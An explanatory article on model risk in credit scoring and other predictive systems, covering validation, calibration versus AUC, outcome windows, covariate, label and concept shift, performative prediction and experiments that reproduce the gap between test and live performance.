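# Model risk in AI systems: why live performance differs from testing, and how monitoring responds

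## What model risk is and how a model goes from testing to live use

A model is a calculation that turns data about a case into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will stop paying. Banks, hospitals and many other organisations act on such estimates. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model's output. In banking, that harm is mainly financial. Developers test a model before anyone relies on it, but its live performance (how well it does on the real cases it handles after release) can fall short of its test results.

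Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will default within 12 months, where default means falling 90 days or more behind on payments, a common threshold. The bank has records of the loans it made in 2022 and 2023, including which ones defaulted. It uses them to fit a model that estimates each borrower's probability of default from what the bank knew on the day of application (income, existing debt, past arrears). It then tests the model on loans it left out of the fitting. In July 2026 it starts using the model on new applicants and rejects those whose predicted probability is above a cut-off. The bank and its figures are invented, but bank supervisors describe the same steps.

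### A wrong model and a misused one

In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), US bank supervisors define model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2024) also counts breaches of law and damage to a firm's reputation. Under both definitions, the harm comes from decisions based on the model. A flawed model therefore carries hardly any model risk if nobody acts on it, and losses from the flaw grow as a bank bases more of its lending on the model.

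The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's letter *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) traces model risk to two sources. A model can contain errors that make its output inaccurate, or people can use a model wrongly or misunderstand its limits. US agencies replaced the guidance covered by the letter in 2026.

An error of the first kind can go unnoticed in the training data. Suppose the bank's loan officers rejected most applicants with recent arrears and approved only those with something else in their favour, such as large savings. Most of those approved repaid. A model fitted only to approved loans will then link recent arrears with good repayment and underestimate the risk of lending to an applicant with arrears and no savings. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, describes this bias in *Credit Card Lending* (2021) and recommends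 that developers include data on rejected applicants to correct it.

A model that works as designed can still be misused. The bank might use its consumer model to score small businesses or to forecast how much money it will lose. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another US bank supervisor, warns against both in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual chapter whose text dates from 2007. A lender should usually use a credit model only for the product, loan size and market it was built for. Credit scores are good at predicting whether a borrower will default but generally poor at predicting the size of the loss. Tests on held-out consumer loans would not reveal either problem, because those loans come from the use the developers had in mind.

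### From development to withdrawal

The model owner, who is responsible for the model's development and use, starts by writing down what the model is for. In this bank, the owner is the head of consumer lending. The developers, here a data science team, then gather past loans and sort them into good and bad. The FDIC puts the normal minimum at 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. The developers have to infer how the rejected applicants would have repaid, since nobody lent to them. They may start with hundreds of candidate inputs, which they cut down to the much smaller group that best predicts default.

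The developers then test the model. For an out-of-sample test, they set aside a random fifth of the 2022 and 2023 loans before fitting and score those loans afterwards. This shows whether the patterns the model has learned hold beyond the loans it was fitted to. It shows little about change over time, because the withheld loans come from the same economy, marketing and lending policy as the rest. For an out-of-time test, the developers score newer loans, from 2024. *Discrete-Time Survival Modelling with Dynamic Industrial Graphs for Mortgage Credit Risk* (2026) tests its model this way, on a separate group of mortgages granted later. An out-of-time test is closer to live use, but it still covers only a limited period in the past.

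Validation, usually done before a model is first used, critically assesses whether the model works as intended and where its limits lie. The PRA says validators should take no part in developing the model and have no stake in whether it is approved, and suggests separate reporting lines and pay incentives as ways to achieve this. Validators examine the model's design, data and assumptions as well as its test results. If a bank urgently needs a model, the Federal Reserve accepts its use before validation is complete, with tighter controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. *Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, gives the final decision to a model approver, often a committee, who may accept a model with known weaknesses if other safeguards compensate for them.

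Releasing a model is partly a software job. OSFI asks for the data used in development to be consistent with the data in live operation, and for tests in the live environment. Otherwise, the model could receive a different quantity under the same name, for example if "income" came from payslips in the training records but is whatever the applicant types into a form in the live system.

From then on the bank's underwriters, the staff who decide on applications, are the model's users. The owner coordinates monitoring, and independent reviewers look at the results. When performance falls outside the range the bank has agreed to accept, the bank can move the cut-off, which the FDIC says is often the easiest option. It can also recalibrate the model, which means keeping its ordering of applicants but correcting the probabilities attached to them, or rebuild it on newer loans. If the bank withdraws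 the model, OSFI expects it to keep the old version for a time as a benchmark or fallback. Internal auditors check whether this whole process works and generally leave the modelling and validation to others.

By the July 2026 release, the newest training loan is two and a half years old and the oldest is four and a half. The 2024 loans could not have been used for testing much earlier, because the last of them needed until the end of 2025 to show whether they would default. The FDIC suggests that scorecards, the points-based form of credit model, are arguably antiquated on the day they enter production.

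### The model and the system around it

Data scientists test a learned function, but a loan decision comes from a larger system that contains it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the learned model from the rest of that system, which includes the data sources and the code that prepares them, the servers, the application that acts on the prediction, and the people who run it. The model is often a small part of the whole. The paper also describes silent failures, in which the software keeps running and returns valid-looking answers while their quality falls.

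Gaps in a data feed can cause model errors. The FDIC notes that some banks have not reported their customers' credit limits to the credit bureaus, the companies that compile borrowers' histories. A scoring model might then use the customer's highest past balance in place of the limit. Someone who owes $1,500 on a card with a $10,000 limit is using 15% of it. If their highest balance was $2,000, the model calculates 75% instead, and their score drops even though neither their behavior nor the formula has changed.

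Losses also depend on decision rules and staff. According to the OCC, most large retail lenders automatically approve applicants with high scores and reject those with low ones, and send borderline cases to a person. Staff may also override the rule, and loans they approve below the cut-off often perform worse than loans above it. If overrides become common, losses can rise even while the model performs exactly as it did in testing. A bank that tracks only total losses would have trouble distinguishing this from a model failure.

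*Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of clinical AI systems after release, found that worsening risk estimates were more strongly and consistently associated with missing inputs and late data than with changes in the patients. This is an association found in hospitals, and it may not hold for lenders.

### Ranking ability and calibration

A credit model's performance has at least two aspects, ranking ability and calibration. Ranking ability is how well the model puts riskier applicants above safer ones. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that the model scores a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If the model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the applicants it gives a 10% chance of default will default.

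To compute the AUC, pair every defaulter with every non-defaulter. Let C be the number of pairs in which the defaulter has the higher predicted risk, D the number in which the defaulter has the lower one, and T the number of ties. Then, as in *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026):

AUC = (C + ½T) / (C + D + T)

A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. The table shows the calculation for five loans and three sets of predictions. Real default rates are far lower and real tests use many more loans, but the arithmetic is the same.

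| Loan | Result after 12 months | Original prediction | Halved prediction | Flat prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | default | 70% | 35% | 40% |
| B | no default | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| C | default | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| D | no default | 30% | 15% | 40% |
| E | no default | 10% | 5% | 40% |
| **Expected defaults** | 2 observed | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| **AUC** | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Pairing each of the two defaulters with each of the three non-defaulters gives six pairs. The original predictions rank five of them correctly, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The error is that loan B has a higher predicted risk than loan C. Halving every prediction does not change the order or the AUC, but the bank would then expect one default when two occur. The flat predictions match the overall default rate but do not distinguish between borrowers.

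Which fault matters depends on the decision. If the bank lends to the two safest applicants, it picks D and E under both the original and the halved predictions. If it lends to everyone below a 25% risk, it accepts only E under the original predictions but C, D and E under the halved ones, and C defaults. Interest rates and loss reserves also depend on the level of risk. In an FDIC example, an industry chart shows that 1 in 20 borrowers at a certain score will go bad, but the bank finds that 5 in 20 do. The scores may still rank borrowers correctly, but the bank has priced its loans for a fifth of the losses it gets.

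Ranking ability and calibration can change separately, and in three recent studies an alarm based only on the AUC would have missed the problem. The credit models in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) kept a modest but steady AUC of between 0.63 and 0.66 across the test years, while the cut-off that best balanced false alarms against missed defaults moved from year to year. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* compared eras in a Silesian intensive care registry covering 2010 to 2020. Many individual risk factors had changed in strength, but these changes partly cancelled out. A model fitted to the earlier patients still ranked later ones well but predicted too many deaths, which re-estimating the average risk can correct. *Validation is not enough* found that calibration worsened earlier than ranking ability, and by more.

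Recalibration can repair much of this. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) measured the average gap between predicted and observed default rates for credit models applied to a later period. The gap was 7 to 8 percentage points, and recalibration cut it by 64 to 93%. However, as the paper acknowledges, the correction used outcomes from the later period, which a bank deciding on loans in that period would not have had yet.

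### Baseline, outcome window and the blind year

To notice any change, the bank needs a baseline, a fixed record of data, scores or results to compare with live behaviour. Its baseline might include the spread of incomes and scores among the 2024 test loans, the AUC on those loans, and the default rate in each score band. If the bank had taken its baseline from an unusually good year, ordinary results would later look like deterioration.

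On the first day of live use, the bank can check whether applicants' incomes or scores differ from the baseline. It has to wait longer to learn whether the predictions were right. This wait is called the outcome window, and here it is 12 months.

If the bank grants a loan on 1 July 2026, with the first payment due on 1 August, even a borrower who never pays anything will not be 90 days late until 30 October. So for about four months the default rate on new loans is zero by definition, however bad the model is. Defaults then appear gradually, but the bank cannot count the loan as a success until July 2027. If it makes 2,000 loans a month, it will have made about 26,000 by the end of that July, when the first 2,000 have complete outcomes. The bank will never learn how the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

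Many credit models have outcome windows of 24 to 36 months, and the OCC warns that waiting that long to judge a model may be unsafe. Lenders can look for earlier signs. The OCC describes lenders that record how the loans used to build the model looked after 3, 6 and 9 months and compare new loans with them at the same age, sometimes counting borrowers who are 60 days late instead of 90. A bank can also get an earlier check by comparing its model's predictions with those of another model, but when the two disagree, either could be wrong.

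A low default count may mean that the borrowers are good or only that the loans are new, and a bank that doesn't correct for the loans' age can confuse the two. *Drift or Immaturity?* (2026) finds that this correction matters, but that trying to estimate how fast each young group of loans is going bad rarely helps. In a first experiment, which the paper has since replaced, one method that tried this under-predicted the default level by about 60% for 2008 and over-predicted it about threefold for 2012.

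Anyone who relies on a model like this bank's needs to know how large the gap between testing and live use tends to be, what causes it, and whether monitoring finds it early enough to change the lending. For a 12-month outcome window, that usually means before the outcomes are complete. The cause might be a different mix of applicants, a change in how often people default or in what predicts default, a software fault, or the effect of the bank's own decisions, and each calls for a different repair. There is little direct evidence on whether monitoring finds the gap that early. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation of it, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluate it in live production.

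## Theory: why live performance can differ from test performance

Suppose the bank's model got 7% of its test cases wrong and now gets 15% of its live cases wrong. A case counts as wrong if the model predicted repayment and the borrower defaulted, or the reverse. The test may have measured the model's error rate inaccurately, the bank may now receive more applicants of a kind the model always predicted poorly, or applicants of the same kind may have started to behave differently. Each cause needs a different fix, so it helps to know how much of the gap each one explains.

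### Splitting the gap into three terms

The full gap is a sum:

live error − measured test error = error in the test estimate + effect of the mix + effect of a changed relation

The first term is present before the model handles any live cases, because a test result is an estimate from a sample. If the true error rate on loans like those in the test is 7%, a test on 1,000 loans has a standard error of √(0.07 × 0.93 / 1,000), or about 0.8 percentage points, so a result anywhere between 5.4% and 8.6% would be unsurprising. A bank that measured 6% would later see a gap of 9 points, one of which would come from sampling error rather than live use. *TRACE* (2026), a method for explaining why an updated model performs differently from its predecessor, gives this kind of error its own term and treats a large value as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model has learned chance patterns in its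 training sample.

Live results, like test results, come from a sample, so the two can differ by chance. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, starts diagnosing a credit model by checking whether chance could explain the change. The method resamples the loans from both periods many times and recomputes the change in the KS statistic, which measures ranking ability as the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of good and bad borrowers. In one simulation, KS had fallen by 20.5%, just past a limit of 20%. The resampled results lay on both sides of the limit, so the prescribed response was to monitor the model more often and not repair it yet.

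For the other two terms, divide the applicants into groups and add up over the groups:

effect of the mix = Σ (live share − test share) × test error

effect of a changed relation = Σ live share × (live error − test error)

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for inputs of any kind, with averages in place of sums. The table applies the formula to two groups of applicants.

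| | Salaried | Self-employed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test: 80% salaried, 20% self-employed | 5% wrong | 15% wrong | 7% |
| Live mix (50/50) with the test error rates | 5% wrong | 15% wrong | 10% |
| Live mix with the live error rates | 5% wrong | 25% wrong | 15% |

Only the mix changes between the first two rows, which adds 3 points to the overall error. Between the last two, the error among the self-employed rises by 10 points, and because they make up half of the applicants, this adds 5 points. The overall figure also doesn't show that the error among salaried applicants is unchanged, so the bank could leave the model alone for them. Singh and colleagues designed their method to address this problem. In their example, a hospital model is 85% accurate at one site and 83% accurate at another, but its accuracy may be much worse for some group of patients.

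The middle row is hypothetical, since nobody observed those applicants with those error rates. The bank can fill it in only because its test included both groups. If students began to apply and the test had included none, the bank would have no test error for them. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) therefore compares the old and new relations only on a shared population, weighted towards cases that are common in both data sets. This produces two mix terms, one for familiar cases that have become more frequent and one for cases the old data hardly contained.

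For example, a model fitted to people in West Virginia predicts who has a job with 70% accuracy there and 61% accuracy in Maryland. If most of the drop came from familiar but difficult cases, refitting the model with more weight on those cases could help. If it came from kinds of people who are rare in West Virginia, someone would have to survey them in Maryland. If it came from a change in the relation between the model's inputs and employment, fixing it would require new outcome data or better inputs.

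With dozens of inputs, almost every applicant has a unique combination of values, so simple counting fails. Wang trains a second model to tell old records from new ones and uses its output to reweight the old records, as do Cai and colleagues. If the two samples are equally large, Wang's formula gives an old record a weight of 4 when the second model estimates an 80% chance that it is new (0.8 / 0.2), and a weight of 99 when the estimate is 99%. In practice, a lack of overlap means that a handful of such records can determine the whole estimate.

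### The parts depend on the order

The split into 3 points for the mix and 5 for the relation comes from changing the mix first. If the error among the self-employed rises first, while the mix is still 80/20, the overall error goes from 7% to 9%. Changing the mix then takes it to 15%, so the relation accounts for 2 points and the mix for 6. The splits differ because the mix alone would have added 3 points and the higher error alone 2. The remaining 3 arise only because both changed, and they count toward whichever change comes second.

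Other methods divide the joint part differently. With Cai and colleagues' shared population, about 4.8 points would come from the mix and 3.2 from the relation. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over every possible order of the causes, giving 4.5 and 3.5 here. All of these splits correctly add up to the same 8 points. To compare one quarter with the next, a bank needs to use one convention consistently.

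The same difficulty affects a much larger gap in medicine. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed a randomised trial of language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Given complete case descriptions written by doctors, the models identified the right condition 95% of the time. People who used the models to work out what was wrong got it right 34% of the time. Raman and colleagues split the gap by dropping the benchmark's assumptions one at a time:

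- With questions in patients' own words, accuracy fell from 95% to 83%.
- With a conversation in place of a single question, it fell to 64%.
- They attribute the remaining 30 points to assumptions about people, such as that users simply adopt the model's answer.

By this count, better benchmarks could close about half the gap, and closing the rest would require studies of what people do with the answers. Splitting the gap by assumption improves on the bank's formula because each part corresponds to something a designer could change. It also takes more work, since someone had to collect the patients' questions to get the 83%. The last 30 points are only the remainder. Raman and colleagues call the split approximate, warn that the size of each part depends on the order of the steps, and use it only as a rough ranking of what to test. They note that the first two steps add up to 31 points whichever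 comes first. That total could change if the assumptions about people came before both.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians classify changes in data by what stays the same. In the table, x stands for a case's inputs and y for its outcome.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, P(x) | Outcomes for given inputs, P(y given x) | More self-employed people apply, but each is as risky as a similar applicant was before |
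| Label shift | The frequency of outcomes, P(y) | Inputs typical of each outcome, P(x given y) | Defaults double, but defaulters look on paper as defaulters always did |
| Concept shift | Outcomes for given inputs, P(y given x) | In the pure case, the mix of inputs | Self-employed people with the same income and debts default more often |

Covariate shift is in principle the mildest of the three. Tasche (2025) points out in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* that a model whose probabilities were right needs no change, because they are still right for each applicant. But real models are less accurate for some applicants than others, and the new mix may contain more of the applicants who are hard to predict. Ranking ability can also fall even if neither the model nor anyone's behaviour changes. When Wang raised the share of a high-risk group from 35% to 75% in a simulation, KS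 fell from 51% to 22%. Reweighting the old data to the new mix lowered the old KS to 21%, so the change in mix accounts for the whole fall.

Whether a change counts as covariate or concept shift also depends on what the bank records. Suppose a growing share of self-employed applicants run new businesses. If the bank records the age of each business, it will see a change in the mix of applicants, which is covariate shift. If it doesn't, self-employed applicants will seem to have become riskier, which will look like concept shift.

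In label shift, ranking ability holds up while calibration fails. Suppose 4% of borrowers defaulted in the test period and 8% do now. The scores typical of defaulters and of non-defaulters are the same as before, so the AUC is too, and Tasche gives this as a general result. But the model now predicts too few defaults. The correction works on odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. With an old default rate p and a new one q:

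corrected odds = predicted odds × [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

The overall odds of default have risen from 4/96 to 8/92, a factor of about 2.09. An applicant with a predicted risk of 10% has odds of 1/9. Multiplying by 2.09 gives odds of 0.23, or a risk of 18.8%. If the bank leaves the model uncorrected and keeps accepting everyone below a predicted 20%, it will accept people whose actual risk is as high as 34%. Doubling each prediction would turn a 60% risk into 120%, and Tasche notes that the odds correction is popular in credit risk because it avoids such results.

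The label shift assumption is popular but may not hold. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, consider it reasonable where the outcome produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. It fits loan applications less well, since people have their incomes and debts before they default. If a recession hits builders harder than nurses, the same correction factor cannot be right for both. Tasche stresses that knowing the new default rate does not settle how to spread the extra risk over applicants, because many corrections produce the same overall rate. Once outcomes are known, analysts can check whether the AUC has changed by more than chance would explain. If it has, the data did not change through label shift alone.

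Concept shift can come from a change in definitions as well as in people. In a medical example from *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018), a model predicts which flu patients will have complications, and the list of what counts as a complication later grows. A bank would cause the same kind of shift by counting borrowers as defaulters when they are 60 days overdue instead of 90. Concept shift has no general correction like the odds factor, so the bank needs cases with both inputs and outcomes to learn the new relation.

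### Reused test sets and mismatched inputs

These terms describe how the numbers changed and leave the cause open. Some causes lie entirely inside the bank.

A model can perform worse live than in testing because the team reused the test set. Suppose a data science team tries 100 versions of a model on the same 1,000 test loans, and every version has a true error rate of 7%. If their mistakes were independent, the best version would typically show an error of about 5% by luck. The team picks that version and reports 5%, but the live error is 7% even though the applicants haven't changed. The effect is usually smaller because versions of one model share many of their mistakes. Unlike ordinary sampling error, which can go either way, picking the best result biases the measured error downward. Testing on loans from a later period doesn't prevent this if the team uses the results to adjust the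 model. The team can avoid this bias by setting aside a sample that nobody uses until the final version has been chosen.

Another reason is a mismatch between the inputs in training and in live use, known as training-serving skew. Naveed and colleagues list it among the properties to monitor in the code that prepares data, where errors can reach a sound model unnoticed. Depending on the fault, the mismatch can look like either kind of shift. If the live software supplies monthly income where the training data held annual income, applicants seem much poorer, which looks like a change of mix. If the software attaches records to the wrong people, incomes and debts look normal overall but predict default less well, which looks like concept shift.

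The second kind of fault occurs in Kenya, where many lenders identify borrowers by phone number. Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026), in *Risk, Data, Alignment*, report on nine months of fieldwork among credit-scoring firms in Nairobi. Phone companies there can resell a number after a period of inactivity. One engineer described a number that has had six or seven owners, most of whom took out digital loans. The history attached to the number then belongs to several people. A bank can test for faults in its own software by running the same applications through the training code and the live code and looking for differences.

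### Outcomes missing for rejected applicants

A bank sees repayment only from people it lends to, so its test measures error only among approved applicants. This can be far from the error among all applicants. Suppose loan officers approve people with recent arrears only if they have large savings. Of 1,000 applicants with arrears, they approve the 100 with large savings, and 5 of them default. Of the 900 they turn down, 270 would have defaulted. The default rate for people with arrears is 5% in the bank's records, but it would have been 27.5% if the bank had lent to all 1,000.

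If the data include savings, the bank can at least see that it has no outcomes for people with arrears and no savings, which is the lack of overlap that Cai and colleagues describe. If the officers looked at bank statements but nobody recorded the balances, the bank cannot see this gap. If a model replaces the officers and approves all 1,000 applicants, 27.5% will default, compared with 5% in its test. Under the formula, this increase would count as a changed relation, although no applicant has changed.

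*Simulating Eutopia* (2026) describes the usual public credit data sets as snapshots taken under a single, fixed acceptance rule, which cannot show how applicants would respond to a different one. After release, the bank sees outcomes only for applicants who pass the model's cut-off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) treats this as a feedback loop, in which each decision affects the data for later training and validation. Wang notes that a new cut-off also changes the mix of approved borrowers, and with it the measured KS statistic, even if the model ranks applicants as well as before.

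### Predictions that change behaviour

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence the outcomes they are about. In their lending example, a bank predicts that an applicant is risky and charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that arise once a model with parameters θ is in use. The quantity that matters is then the performative risk:

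PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on the data D(θ)

An ordinary test measures a model's loss on old data, generated while another model or people made the decisions. No test set, however large or carefully chosen, can contain borrowers' reactions to a model that nobody has used yet.

If the bank responds by retraining, the model's predictions can gradually catch up with the default rate they influence. Suppose borrowers of a certain type default at a rate of 6% when they pay the standard interest rate. The bank charges more when it predicts more risk, which raises the default rate by a quarter of a percentage point for each percentage point predicted. The model was trained on standard-rate loans, so it predicts 6%. When the bank sets interest rates using that prediction, 7.5% of the borrowers default. The retrained model predicts 7.5%, and 7.9% default. With further retraining, the predicted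 and actual default rates both approach 8%.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining would produce the same model. It is well calibrated, but 2 of the 8 points in its predicted default rate come from the interest rate it led the bank to charge. A stable model need not have the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the loss function is smooth and curved strongly enough, and if the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In the example, if each predicted point added more than a full point to the default rate, every round of retraining would raise the prediction further.

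Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge even when the feedback is strong, though to a different point from the unpenalised one. In a simple setting like this example, the strength of the feedback can be calculated from two rounds of retraining. The prediction rose by 1.5 points and then by 0.375, a ratio of 0.25. This ratio is the quarter of a point in the example, and it implies an end point of 8%. With a 12-month outcome window, however, two rounds take at least two years. Hardt also shows that if borrowers or their reactions change in the meantime, the calculation no longer isolates the feedback without further assumptions.

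Feedback can also change the mix of applicants. In the stylised market of *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), safer borrowers are more sensitive to interest rates, so higher rates drive them away and leave the lender with riskier applicants. The loan itself can also change a borrower's risk. In the lending model of *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), it can lower the risk by tiding someone over or raise it by adding to an unmanageable debt.

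Organisations sometimes predict an outcome in order to prevent it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, discuss US school districts that predict which students will fail to graduate and then help them. If the help works, the predictions look wrong. For lending, Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a model could handle the effect of interest rates by taking the rate as an input. They expect more trouble from customers who change their behaviour to get a better score.

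A data scientist at a large Kenyan bank told Mwesigwa and colleagues that customers could raise their credit limit by using their accounts more often once they understood the rule. The bank restricted how much they could gain this way and gave most of the weight to credit bureau data. To see the effect on a model, suppose 1,000 customers with busy accounts have a default rate of 4%. Another 1,000, with a default rate of 12%, learn the rule and start moving money back and forth to make their accounts look busy. The default rate among busy accounts is now 8%, although no customer has become more likely to default.

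In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) stress that gaming changes the relation between inputs and outcomes, so correcting for a new mix of inputs would not account for this change. They propose estimating how hard each behaviour is to fake and fitting the model accordingly, and they tested this remedy in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They also found in simulations that gaming can sometimes improve predictions, when the willingness to do it is itself informative about the person.

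### Why inputs alone cannot reveal concept shift

A bank would like to notice a changed relation at once, without waiting 12 months for outcomes. Here are two years of applicants:

- Year 1: half are salaried and default at a rate of 4%; half are self-employed and default at a rate of 12%.
- Year 2: half are salaried and default at a rate of 12%; half are self-employed and default at a rate of 4%.

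The inputs are the same in both years, and so are the predictions of a model fitted in year 1. The overall default rate is also 8% in both years. But in year 2 the model ranks the two groups in the wrong order.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) argues that any monitoring figure a bank calculates without outcomes is a function of the inputs. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of the figure, whatever happens to the outcomes. This includes the model's scores and stated confidence, which are both calculated from the inputs. When the paper simulated pure concept shift, none of its indicators changed at all. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that a larger sample without outcomes describes the inputs more precisely but still does not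 show which outcomes go with them.

Assumptions can make up for missing outcomes. According to *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), a method that works for any classifier can estimate live accuracy without outcomes only if its assumptions, the old data and the new inputs together determine the new relation between inputs and outcomes. Label shift is one such assumption, and Lipton and colleagues use it to estimate a new outcome rate from a model's predictions alone.

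Suppose the model flags 60% of borrowers who default and 10% of those who don't. With a default rate of 4%, it flags 12% of all borrowers. If it now flags 14%, the default rate could be 8% or about 4.4%, depending on what changed. Under label shift it must be 8%, because 0.6 × 8% + 0.1 × 92% = 14%. It is only about 4.4% if the bank has more borrowers of the kind the model flags, each as risky as before.

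So a change in the inputs is weak evidence about performance. It may be harmless, and the most damaging changes may leave the inputs unchanged. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that practitioners rely on measures of input drift because they lack current outcomes, even though these measures correlate weakly with losses in performance. Monitors that track errors instead of inputs attribute every alarm to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, although a new mix of inputs can also trigger one (Oda, 2026, *What Changed?*).

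Outcomes from only part of the forecast period offer a way around the limit. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of the limit for models that rank shares, then uses these partial outcomes to avoid it. Lenders do much the same when they compare arrears after 3, 6 and 9 months.

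## Experiments that reproduce the gap

A lender whose model does worse in live use than in testing rarely knows everything that changed. In an experiment, researchers choose how the test data differ from the data that stand in for live use, so they can trace a drop in performance to a cause. The experiments are somewhat less realistic, because researchers often pick changes that are unusually large or easy to make.

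### Equal test scores, different models

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting values, which are determined by a number called the seed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the seed. On ordinary test photographs the copies were almost equally accurate, with an average of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

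D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but may behave differently elsewhere. Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this rate, but not β or D separately. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both β = 0.4 with D = 5 and β = 0.3 with D = 10, so testing on early data can't distinguish between the two pairs. In the standard epidemic model, the first pair leads to a peak with about 15% of the population infected at once, and the second to about 30%.

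In a medical experiment closer to live use, researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, then tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. Two copies with nearly identical calibration on the familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one. The new camera supplied only 287 images, but that small sample doesn't easily explain the extra variation.

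Simple models have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a linear model that predicts eye pressure from genes, each using a different selection of nearly interchangeable genetic markers. The versions did about equally well on British test subjects, and their ranking on those subjects was only weakly correlated with their ranking on other subjects (0.135). Developers of credit scorecards also choose among overlapping inputs, such as several measures of existing debt, although none of these experiments used credit data.

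The seed explains the differences between copies of a model but little of their average drop in accuracy. All 50 image classifiers did badly on pixelated photographs, losing about 56 points on average, while the choice of seed typically changed the result by two or three points. So if a bank has two models that tie on held-out loans, it has a reason to test them on other data before choosing, but picking the better one may close only a small part of the gap.

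### Which shift does the damage in tabular data

Most credit models use tabular data, with one row per applicant and one column per input. Two studies from 2023 tested many kinds of model on such data after deliberately changing the population, and point to different causes of the gap.

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) tried 19 methods on 15 prediction tasks. For each task, they trained models on some groups of people or institutions and tested them on others. For home-secured loans, they split borrowers by an outside risk estimate, and a well-tuned standard model was 22.6 percentage points less accurate on the unseen risk group than on the familiar one. For predicting income in a new region of the United States, the loss was 1.3 points. The team kept only tasks with a clear gap, so these figures don't measure how common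 such gaps are. The home-loan test is also unlike most lending, because few lenders would switch entirely from one risk group to another.

Those of the 19 methods meant to make models robust to a change of population narrowed the gap mainly by doing worse on the population they were trained on. None of them consistently beat standard methods based on decision trees. The gap tended to be larger where the frequency of the outcome had changed more (correlation of about 0.7). An exploratory analysis suggested that the rest of the gap came mostly from covariate shift (a new mix of inputs) rather than concept shift (a changed relation between inputs and outcomes).

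Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, found the opposite in their WhyShift collection. They moved models between places, using US census and traffic data, and split each loss of accuracy by cause with the shared-population method of Cai and colleagues. In 87% of the 169 pairs of populations with a loss of more than 8 points, the changed relation between inputs and outcome accounted for over half of the loss (the figure in the paper's introduction is 80%). The table gives some examples.

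| Change | Prediction task | Loss of accuracy | Share due to a changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York to Bogotá | Taxi trips | 16.1 points | 100% |
| California to Puerto Rico | Income | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 points | 62% |
| 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | Income | 11.2 points | 0% |

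The last row is an artificial test in which the team changed the age mix and kept the state the same. Among the natural changes, a new mix of inputs was prominent only when time passed. A bank that enters a new country resembles the first three rows, while one that keeps lending in the same market is closer to the fourth, so the 87% figure is more relevant to expansion than to ageing models.

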